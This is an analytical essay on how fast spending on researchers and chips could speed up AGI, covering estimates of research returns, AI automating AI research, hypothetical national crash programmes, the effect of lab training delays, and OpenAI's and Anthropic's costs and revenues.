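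Cunningham and colleagues have a simpler estimate that better fits a programme buying researchers and chips together. They take total research input to have tripled each year, because the leading companies' staff has grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips a little over threefold. They also use a threefold annual gain in pretraining efficiency. The two growth rates are equal, so their ratio, *r*, is 1.

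The estimate of input growth in that calculation is fairly reliable, but the estimate of output growth is not. Cunningham and colleagues list other published rates of algorithmic progress, from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year when all stages of training are included. With the same growth in input, those rates imply values of *r* from 0.4 to 2.1. Doubling the research effort would multiply efficiency by 1.3 at the low end of that range and by more than 4 at the high end.

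| What the estimate covers | Research input | r | Efficiency gain from doubling the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | Research effort | 0.32 | 1.25-fold |
| Computer chess | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 1.8-fold |
| Linear programming | Published authors | 1.1 | 2.1-fold |
| Computer vision | Published authors | 1.4 | 2.6-fold |
| Reinforcement learning | Published authors | 1.6 | 3-fold |
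| Solvers for logic puzzles | Published authors | 3.5 | 11-fold |
| AI software, compute fixed (Davidson and Houlden) | AI labour | 1.2 | 2.3-fold |
| Language models (Cunningham and colleagues) | People and compute | 1 | 2-fold |

For a programme that spends money on both people and chips, a value near 1 is a sensible starting point, but anything from 0.5 to 2 is hard to rule out.

### Progress that depends on scale

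All these estimates treat efficiency as a single number that applies to models of every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to find out which inventions were responsible for the 22,000-fold increase in language models' efficiency that earlier research had estimated between 2012 and 2023.

The researchers began with small models, removing or replacing one modern component at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same performance. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains together gave 21.7, but a model that combined the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that the transformer replaced. Published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting up text and a design that activates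 only part of the network at a time raised the total to about 76, which left a gap of nearly 300-fold.

Next they trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and compared how fast each improved with compute. The transformer improved faster, so its advantage grew with scale. If that trend holds up to 2023 training budgets, the early transformer is 352 times as efficient as the LSTM at that scale. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more training data, multiplies efficiency by another 3.7. The remaining improvements bring the total gain to 3,360 times. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling, the two innovations whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88% of that gain, measured in orders of magnitude.

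The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error when extrapolated to the frontier. Researchers have also spent far more time learning how to train large transformers than large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction, the two innovations still made up most of the gains they could explain. However, they ran no experiments on training data, and their study ends before reasoning models appeared.

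By contrast, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, attribute efficiency gains mostly to the accumulation of many small changes, and less to breakthroughs like the transformer. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are better evidence than a general description of the field, for the period and components they tested. But the gains they found total 6.5 times too little to explain the original estimate of a 22,000-fold gain. Many small changes, especially in data, could account for the difference.

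If Gundlach and colleagues are right, *r* depends on what one compares a new model with. They describe a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same modern design, with no new discoveries after the first year. The models' efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year as they get bigger, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. If research input tripled every year over the same period, the first comparison would give an *r* of 0.4 and the second an *r* of zero. The apparent progress in the first comparison comes entirely from buying more chips.

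A programme that hires researchers without buying chips improves efficiency more slowly. It could also overlook the best ideas, because a method that helps only in large models may look mediocre in a small-scale test. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reports research at the University of Chicago suggesting that the improvements that help most at scale also need the most compute to find and validate.

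Cunningham and colleagues accept that the usual formula, in which capability depends on efficiency multiplied by training compute, is wrong. They illustrate the problem with an extreme alternative, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and training compute. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further does nothing until the developer buys more compute. Doubling both from 100 to 200 quadruples capability.

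They also offer a more hopeful explanation for the same history. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected ever larger computers and had little reason to look for anything else. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might turn to methods that make better use of small training runs, as academics with little computing power already do. The past can't show how well that would work, since compute has grown throughout. A forecaster should therefore be more confident about the return to a programme that expands both research and computing than about one that relies on researchers alone.

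### AI as a research input

A programme can also spend its money on AI that does research. This changes the equation, because each better model then contributes to the next round of research. If AI did all the work on a fixed number of chips, *I* would rise in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* would be proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress would speed up by itself if λ were greater than β, or equivalently if *r* were greater than 1. This threshold does not apply to a programme that employs people.

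Forethought explains the threshold with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, after which the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second takes 1.5 months, and each later one is faster than the last. In theory efficiency would become infinite after eight months, though real software would reach some physical limit first.

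When *r* is only slightly above 1, progress accelerates slowly. With Davidson and Houlden's central values, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last, and progress starts to slow again after efficiency has risen by a few factors of ten. Most of the speed in their forecast comes from AI first replacing human researchers. They assume that 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each human, and that software progress then becomes about eight times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32. Overall, they estimate about a 60% chance of at least three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of ten years of progress in one.

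AI doesn't yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether it already contributes enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A threefold gain in efficiency corresponds to about seven points on this scale. If *r* is 1, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for this to happen.

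One comparison uses the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and the later Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Even if that figure is right and AI had added nothing to their productivity at the start, the gain is 9% a point. To reach the threshold, staff would have needed to become more than nine times as productive over those 16 points.

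This conclusion depends on the value of *r*, which is uncertain. If algorithmic progress has been tenfold a year, then *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to roughly 7% a point, which a fourfold gain would exceed. But Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. METR surveyed technical workers in early 2026 and got answers between 1.4-fold and twofold. Even a twofold gain is only about 4% a point, which would fall short of the threshold under either assumption about *r*.

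The other evidence mostly shows how quickly AI's role is growing. Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, though discoveries didn't necessarily rise as much. In a comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently thinks this is a good use of scarce chips, but the figure doesn't measure how much research progress resulted.

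A METR study described by Cunningham and colleagues measured the gain directly by having AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, whereas each 1% increase in speed took about $2,500 worth of human contributors' labour. But the agents' progress levelled off once spending reached a few thousand dollars per run, while human researchers kept finding improvements beyond that point. A programme that put most of its budget into agents like these would soon get little further progress for its money, and its rivals could afford the same cheap improvements.

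## How far a national crash programme could speed up AGI

These estimates of *r* come from research efforts that grew over years. A government could instead multiply spending within months, as the United States did for the atomic bomb and the moon landings. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, argue that the gain from such a surge in AGI funding would depend mainly on the state of the science when the money arrived.

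### Surface area and the runway

Levin and Maas think that a US government programme begun in 1932 to build an atomic bomb by 1935 would probably have failed even with 40% of GDP, a hundred times the Manhattan Project's peak share. Physicists did not discover nuclear fission until the end of 1938, so in 1932 an official with unlimited money would not have known whom to hire or what to ask them to do. By 1942 physicists could divide the job into problems such as separating isotopes, working the metals and shaping the explosives, and give each to a different team.

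Levin and Maas use the term *surface area* for how far a problem can be split into parts that people can work on at the same time. Solving a problem with little surface area takes a series of theoretical advances, each dependent on the one before, so hiring thousands of PhDs won't speed it up much. The parallelisation penalty λ describes a similar constraint but is constant, whereas surface area can grow as a field matures.

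Levin and Maas say the field is on the *runway* once it has grown enough that the main discoveries have been made and a massively funded project could finish the remaining work within a few years. They have in mind about three and a half years, like the Manhattan Project, or at most eight, like Apollo, for work that would otherwise take more than a decade. Governments can misjudge when to start, as Levin and Maas think DARPA did with Strategic Computing. But they argue that it is worth preparing for a well-timed project even if nine out of ten start too early.

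To judge what a government might pay for a sprint, they collected the costs of earlier megaprojects:

| Project | Cost per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| LIGO (gravitational-wave detector) | under $33 million | 19 years |
| Human Genome Project | $400 million | 13 years |
| Large Hadron Collider | $475 million | about 10 years |
| ITER (fusion reactor) | just under $2 billion | 12 years, projected |
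| International Space Station | $11–15 billion | 10 years |
| F-35 fighter | $16 billion | 60 years, projected |
| Manhattan Project or Apollo, as the same share of GDP in 2020 | $80 billion | peak year |

The last row exaggerates the contrast a little, because it compares a peak with averages. Even so, governments have paid far more for strategic advantage than for scientific interest. The compute to train GPT-3 cost about $12 million, less than one F-35's missiles and its pilot's helmet. Levin and Maas loosely defined a sprint as a programme ten to a hundred times larger than existing AGI projects, and thought only a few of the richest states could afford one.

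They considered three possibilities. The first, which they thought most likely, was that the runway lay ahead because researchers still had to discover some basic ingredient of intelligence. The second was that the field had already reached the runway without noticing, and somebody only had to enlarge GPT-3 until it became AGI, "whether this would come at the level of GPT-5 or GPT-12". The third was that there might never be a runway, because a single cheap discovery could suddenly turn existing systems into AGI and a crash programme would have had nothing to do beforehand.

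They judged this last possibility unlikely because the atomic bomb, the moon landings, LIGO, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider all took large-scale engineering. That is weak evidence, since they had picked those cases for being large engineering projects, which would have excluded any technology that needed only one clever idea.

### The 2020 test, applied now

Levin and Maas relied mainly on the behaviour of well-informed people to infer that the field had not reached the runway. Almost no leading laboratory claimed to have a full engineering plan for AGI, and there were no credible rumours of a secret state programme. No laboratory had even multibillion-dollar annual funding, although five technology companies each spent more than $10 billion a year on research and development and could have paid for it.

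The answer on funding has since reversed. OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round in March 2025, and Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent roughly $400 billion on capital investment that year, largely on data centres. The answer on plans has partly reversed too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. The behaviour of the field's best-informed members therefore suggests that it is now on the runway.

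But heavy investment should raise a forecaster's confidence that the field is ready by less than a lack of it should lower that confidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the field is on the runway, and expects heavy investment with 90% probability if it is and 60% if it isn't. Seeing no heavy investment would lower the 20% to 6%, while seeing heavy investment would raise it only to 27%. The 60% is high because companies have other reasons to invest. They can earn money from AI that falls well short of AGI, and they fear being left behind by competitors. Investors also copy one another, so a dozen of them may be acting on a single judgement.

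A lack of investment can also mislead. If scaled-up versions of today's methods do produce AGI, then a large programme could already have sped up its arrival in 2020, but almost no one with money recognised this.

Levin and Maas proposed other signs of readiness, which are harder to assess but more relevant to how much a crash programme could speed up AGI. One is that progress depends on things money can buy, which it does, since compute accounts for most of the cost of AI research. Another is that researchers can test ideas quickly. They can in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the result, but not where someone has to use a product for months to judge it. A third is a known relation between inputs and results. Scaling laws provide one for a model's loss, but nobody has one for AGI.

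Unlike the atomic bomb by 1942, AGI still has no agreed list of sub-problems whose solutions would together produce it. Optimists reply that AGI may not need one, because a single procedure (training a larger model, then training it further on harder tasks) has solved many problems that people once expected to tackle separately.

### Whether an idea is missing

The most ambitious version of that reply is that present methods need only produce an AI that can find any ideas still missing for AGI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to be trained into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build something smarter. Dario Amodei likewise thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human help.

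Several prominent researchers disagree, though they don't agree on what is missing. Yann LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own company, said repeatedly that year that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI. He wants to build *world models*, which learn (largely from video) to predict the consequences of actions. His favourite argument is a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain roughly two megabytes a second:

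16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10^6 bytes ≈ 10^14 bytes

That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that text is too poor a source for learning how the world works.

The calculation wrongly treats all bytes as equally informative. Most of what a child sees is nearly identical to what they saw a moment before. Children blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still grow up intelligent, so the 10^14 bytes can't be essential. LeCun's argument is stronger for robots than for the cognitive work by which most people define AGI. It also doesn't establish whether a world model needs a new principle or just more video.

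Richard Sutton's objection is more awkward for believers in scaling, because they often cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called language models a dead end. He argued that they learn to imitate what people would say and, because they have no goal in the world, have no way of finding out that they were wrong. Animals, in contrast, pursue goals, see what happens and learn from it throughout their lives.

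This describes pretraining fairly well. But companies now follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a computer checks whether it succeeded, so there is a goal and a right answer. Patel replied that imitation gives this learning a good starting point. Sutton still has a point about learning on the job, since using a model doesn't normally change its parameters. How much this matters is less clear than it was in 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 once it could keep its reasoning between requests. A good memory therefore seems to replace at least some of the learning Sutton has in mind, although a puzzle takes far less time than the years a person spends learning on the job.

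The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks fail unpredictably on problems unlike those in their training data. He thinks they need to be combined with symbolic methods, meaning explicit rules that apply to every case. In August 2025 he called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". A month earlier, however, he had claimed partial vindication because the newest models could write and run computer code, which is symbolic. If he is right about that, it is the best argument against his own pessimism, because companies added what was missing through ordinary engineering with existing tools, as one would expect if the path to AGI requires no new breakthrough.

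Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who did as much as anyone to establish scaling, told Patel in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to another age of research. He thought a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything, because models generalise much worse than people. The loss of OpenAI's models has fallen much faster since early 2026, which is good evidence against a plateau. It doesn't count for much against Sutskever's view, though, because he expected research to help and new ideas may have produced much of the improvement.

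A milder doubt concerns the judgement that research requires. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) modifies a model from the AI Futures Project by distinguishing between two skills. One is predicting whether a small experiment will also work at large scale, which AI can practise because the result is measurable. The other is knowing whether a better measurement reflects anything of real value. He assumes that AI improves at this second skill only a sixth as fast, which moves the forecast date for AI surpassing top experts in nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. In this version, AI still acquires both skills, but the second comes slowly because people have to try things out in the real world, and a government can't speed that up much by buying chips.

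Results since 2020 favour those who expected present methods to go a long way. Critics have repeatedly said that some ability would need a new principle, and refinements of existing methods have then supplied a good part of it. This suggests that present methods can be developed far enough to do work that a computer can check. It is weaker evidence that they can do physical work or work that takes months of learning on the job. If a new principle is necessary, a crash programme would do better to support many small groups with different ideas than to build one enormous data centre.

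### Epoch AI's calculation

If the field is on the runway, it is possible to calculate what a government could add. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, Epoch AI, July 2025) does this for a hypothetical US programme that combines the private sector's AI chips under one organisation and spends a share of GDP comparable to the Manhattan Project's or Apollo's.

The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP at its peak, which in 2025 was about $122 billion a year. At the height of Apollo, 0.8% went to NASA, equivalent to $244 billion. (Levin and Maas put Apollo at 0.4% as well. Berg and Ho's higher figure covers the whole space agency.) Berg and Ho then assumed three years of spending at the higher rate, followed by a training run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

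0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second per dollar × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

The 0.8 is the share of the budget spent on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with each dollar buying 30% more computing power than the year before. The 2.2 × 10^10 is the computing power a dollar bought with Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip. The 0.4 reflects that training runs achieve only about 40% of a chip's theoretical speed. Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones doubles the speed.

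Berg and Ho checked this result by estimating how many chips US companies would own. The companies already had AI hardware worth about $99 billion, and if Nvidia's sales continued on trend, they would buy another $230 billion worth a year on average. By the end of 2027 they would own the equivalent of 27 million H100s. Berg and Ho estimated that these chips could perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. Assuming 40% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, as before, gives a little under 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which matches the headline figure they chose. A training run of that size would be about 500 times larger than the largest up to then, which was for xAI's Grok 3, and about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's.

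Berg and Ho estimated that such a run would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than the average consumption of New York City (5.7) and slightly more than the capacity of the world's largest nuclear plant. They thought the government could get this much power, because power companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. Building 7.4 gigawatts might cost only about $8 billion, which left plenty of money to pay extra for speed. The Defense Production Act would also let the government have its own orders filled first.

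The power estimate is probably too low. If all 27 million chips were actual H100s, they would draw about 38 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads. Berg and Ho reasonably reduced this by assuming that newer chips use less energy, but they also multiplied it by a utilisation of 0.4. If this is the same 40% they used to calculate training compute, it shouldn't be applied to power, because a chip that is waiting for data still uses a lot of it. Without that factor, the requirement is 18.5 gigawatts, and the planned gas plants would supply less than half of it. The true figure is probably between Berg and Ho's estimate and 18.5 gigawatts. The programme could still divide the run among several sites, an option Berg and Ho set aside because they were testing the hardest case.

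### Old chips, new money and the two years

Berg and Ho concluded that the programme would bring training compute forward by about two years, because an earlier Epoch AI report had projected a run of roughly this size only by the end of the decade. Extrapolating from Grok 3 gives a smaller gain. If training compute grew fourfold each year from early 2025, it would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in about the middle of 2029, a year and a half later than under the programme. With fivefold growth, it would reach that level around the start of 2029.

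Most of the gain would come from concentrating the country's AI chips rather than from new money. The programme's training run would be nine or ten times larger than the run of about 2 × 10^28 FLOP that the trend would have produced by the end of 2027. Berg and Ho estimate that putting the chips under one organisation would multiply the compute available to the largest project by four or five, which is about a year's growth at a rate of fourfold a year. The remaining factor of about two comes from using nearly all the chips for one training run, whereas companies normally need many of them for experiments and customers.

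New money accounts for none of the calculated speed-up, because private companies were already projected to buy about as much hardware as the government would have bought for $244 billion a year. In effect, the programme in the calculation takes over spending that was expected anyway.

A government could instead add its $244 billion to the private total. In 2025 that would have raised purchases of new hardware by about 85%, which is worth roughly five months at fourfold annual growth. The same sum is worth about four months if the baseline is the $400 billion that four companies alone invested in 2025, and private spending has grown since. Both estimates assume that chipmakers could fill the extra orders at the same price. If they couldn't, the government would mostly be pooling chips that American companies would otherwise have bought, at great expense.

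Time is a harder constraint than money. Going from Grok 3 to 2 × 10^29 FLOP requires nearly three tenfold increases in training compute. Developers normally run experiments and trial versions at each size before they risk a larger run, because larger models have problems that smaller ones didn't. Berg and Ho cite GPT-4.5, which took longer and much more human effort than OpenAI expected. If each tenfold increase took nine months, these steps alone would take two years.

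The other danger is that a war over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, could cut off the chip supply on which the calculation depends. A government would be most likely to start a crash programme during a confrontation with China. Berg and Ho acknowledge the risk of war and the effect on prices, but include neither in their numbers.

Even a real two-year gain in training compute would bring AGI less than two years closer, because progress also depends on better methods, which a larger data centre does not automatically speed up. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic progress makes its use three to ten times more efficient each year. Effective compute then grows 12- to 40-fold a year, so a training run nine times larger than expected is worth only seven to eleven months of growth. Pooling alone, which makes the run 4.5 times larger, is worth five to seven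 months.

Pooling could also speed up research. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that 3.5 times as much compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. By the same rule, a pooled project with four or five times the leading company's compute would work slightly more than twice as fast. This is an upper estimate, because the leading company already learns from its rivals' results, and a single organisation might abandon approaches that one of several competitors would have pursued.

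The time saved would then depend on how much work remains. If AGI is four years away, doubling the pace saves two years, but if it is eighteen months away, doubling the pace saves at most nine months, minus the time it takes to merge the companies. A programme launched at the end of 2026 would start too late for most of the purchases in Berg and Ho's plan. For a launch now, a gain of a few months to a year is easier to defend than two years. A larger gain is possible if AGI is within reach but still several years away.

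### What governments have done

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation. It wanted the government to give AI and data-centre companies long contracts and priority for supplies. Levin and Maas had predicted this kind of reasoning. Once a government believes it could sprint to AGI, it realises that its rival could too, and each has a motive to start first even if neither wanted a race.

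No government is publicly known to have started such a programme. In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to invest up to $500 billion in data centres over four years, but the money was private. The Department of Energy repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project, and in November 2025 Trump ordered it to begin the Genesis Mission, which connects the national laboratories' supercomputers and data so that scientists can train AI for research. The mission is a government programme, but it aims to speed up science and leaves AI companies in control of their own chips.

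Other governments have also aimed lower than AGI. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mainly aims to spread AI through industry and public services. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large shared data centres. If the European Union spent the same share of its GDP as the Manhattan Project did of America's, it would spend that much in about three months.

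By September 2026, American policy encouraged AI development and supervised it lightly. Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on what he calls "Super Intelligence", which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). At the same meeting he backed building more data centres (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord did not pool chips or commit public money to building AGI.

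One reason for the lack of urgency may be that private companies have already given the United States a large lead. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If the largest American developer has between a fifth and a quarter of the national total, as Berg and Ho's estimate for pooling implies, it has about twice as much as all of China. Even a Chinese programme that pooled every chip in the country would start well behind that company. Its best hope of catching up quickly would be to steal or copy American methods.

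### The reverse case: a six-week delay

By late 2026, people close to the leading companies were arguing more about slowing AI down than about a crash programme. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full stop but wants democratic governments and industry to control the pace. Anthropic postponed its pretraining run from November to January to improve security and alignment, and Amodei calls this six-week delay "very substantial" in the passage that StanislavKrym quotes. Lifland's median estimate is that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, about a seventeenth of the delay.

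Little time is lost because Anthropic postponed only its next pretraining run, and its researchers could keep running experiments and improving its current models. If Larsen and colleagues are right that existing pretrained models may be good enough to become superhuman researchers, that run isn't even on the shortest path to dangerous AI.

Waiting also improves the training run. If algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, six weeks of it make training about 30% more efficient, and the company may have more chips by then. A model that starts training in January can therefore turn out better than if it had started in November, so the company makes up part of the delay as soon as the run finishes. Larsen and colleagues call this effect an overhang. If a company limits its training runs but keeps discovering better methods, the unused methods accumulate, and it can catch up quickly once the limit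 ends.

Restrictions on research itself cause much longer delays. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If it did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland's median estimate is a delay of about two weeks to full automation of that research and about four weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock estimate that the same rule would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During each wait, researchers can't use the newest model, but they can still use the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

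Larsen and Dean expect a 15% cap on capabilities research to cause a year's delay by directly reducing experiments. A company that now devotes 64% of its compute to capabilities would have less than a quarter as much compute for that work. By Parrack's rule of thumb, its research would run at slightly less than half its former speed.

All these figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Changing one assumption, about research judgement, moved ronbodkin's forecast by twenty months. The difference between two runs of one model is more reliable than the date either run gives, because many errors affect both runs equally. But if new pretrained models matter more than the AI Futures Project assumes, the true delay could be several times longer. Amodei's "very substantial" could also describe a small effect on the date of dangerous AI, because he was comparing six weeks with the few months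 that separate American companies.

If postponing one training run by six weeks delays AGI by a few days, a government that brings one forward by six weeks probably speeds AGI up by only a few days too. Berg and Ho's programme would use nearly all of its chips on a single 100-day run, leaving its researchers almost none for experiments during that time.

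## What private AGI programmes have bought so far

Companies run the largest dedicated AGI programmes so far, and they divide their chips very differently from Berg and Ho's imagined government programme. They use most of their research compute for experiments and only a small part for the training runs that produce finished models. In 2026 journalists obtained OpenAI's audited accounts and Anthropic filed to go public, so outsiders can now see fairly well what their programmes cost and earn.

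### From $11 million to $50 billion

OpenAI's tax filings show that it spent about $11 million in 2016, its first full year, and that more than $7 million of this went to staff. In 2022, the year it released ChatGPT, it expected to spend about $545 million, according to documents that *Fortune* described. Computing and data accounted for $416 million of that and staff for $89 million. Spending had grown fiftyfold in six years, while the share that went to staff had fallen from about two thirds to one sixth. (The 2022 figures leave out stock options, which probably made a good deal of difference.)

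*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives OpenAI's audited figures for 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute alone for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 compute budget.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its figures for 2025 come from a draft prospectus seen by Reuters and summarised in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) covers the first half of 2026, using the published filing. The figures for 2024 are derived from Anthropic's operating loss that year and the twelvefold growth of its revenue in 2025.

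| Billions of dollars | Revenue | Costs | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 3.7 | 12.5 | 8.8 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.1 | 34.0 | 20.9 |
| Anthropic, 2024 | about 0.4 | about 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.6 | 12.7 | 8.1 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 16.3 | 17.0 | 0.7 |

Newspapers usually quote much larger losses, such as $80.7 billion for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that is an accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money with notes that convert into shares, so the amount it owed the noteholders rose when the shares became more valuable. The charge grows when investors become more optimistic about the company, so it doesn't measure what the research cost.

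Google DeepMind's costs are much harder to estimate. DeepMind's British accounts show a loss of £477 million in 2019 and a profit of £44 million in 2020, after its revenue tripled to £826 million. But nearly all of that revenue came from other companies in the Alphabet group, so Alphabet in effect decided whether its laboratory made a profit. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group in 2023, and Alphabet does not report the laboratory's chips separately from the rest of Google's.

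Strategic Computing cost about a billion dollars over eleven years. In 2025 OpenAI spent that much every eleven days, or the inflation-adjusted equivalent about every month. A national crash programme would still have spent much more, since the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP was equivalent to $122 billion in 2025.

### Experiments, pay and customers

Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on compute for serving customers. These estimates rely on investor documents that included projections for the last quarter. The documents spread the cost of some research compute over "multiple years", which Epoch AI guessed meant two.

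OpenAI spent only about $500 million of the $5 billion on the final training runs of models it released. For one of these models, GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated the cost by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the hourly rent per chip. Its ranges were 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 an hour. The low figures give $130 million and the high ones $1.2 billion, though the true cost is unlikely to be at either extreme.

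Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two small Chinese companies, using the accounts that the two published when they listed in Hong Kong. Final training runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai and 9.6% at OpenAI. The rest paid for experiments, machine-generated training data and models that the companies never released. Final runs came to about 4% of everything OpenAI spent in 2024, so judging the cost of an AGI programme by the price of training its best model would greatly underestimate it.

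The next table adds Epoch AI's breakdowns for three other companies. Anthropic's comes from late-2025 press reports. For both Anthropic and OpenAI, staff costs can't be separated from the remaining costs.

| Share of total costs | Research compute | Serving customers | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 40% | 14% | 46% with other | |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 42% | 28% | 30% with other | |
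| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% |

The draft prospectus later put Anthropic's 2025 costs at $12.7 billion, rather than the $9.7 billion that Epoch AI had used. Compute and infrastructure took $7.3 billion, only slightly more than Epoch AI's figure, so most of the difference was in pay and other costs. These made up closer to 42% of total costs than 30%.

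OpenAI's accounts give a rough idea of what its researchers cost. The company spent $7.8 billion on research and development in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that $5 billion of this went on compute, which leaves $2.8 billion. In 2025 OpenAI spent $19.2 billion, of which $10.6 billion went to Microsoft, probably for training and experiments, leaving $8.6 billion. Most of the remainder in both years was probably pay, including shares, although OpenAI may also have bought some compute from other suppliers in 2025.

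Cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Adding Microsoft's spending on data centres to OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would therefore count the same chips twice. But the payments alone leave out the risk that the cloud companies take by building ahead of demand. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* found in June 2026 that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. Not all of that spending is for AGI. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute had less than half the world's total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers and to other uses, such as recommending videos.

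### What the programmes have produced

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the broadest measure of results, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly equalled it the same month.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had made with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers.

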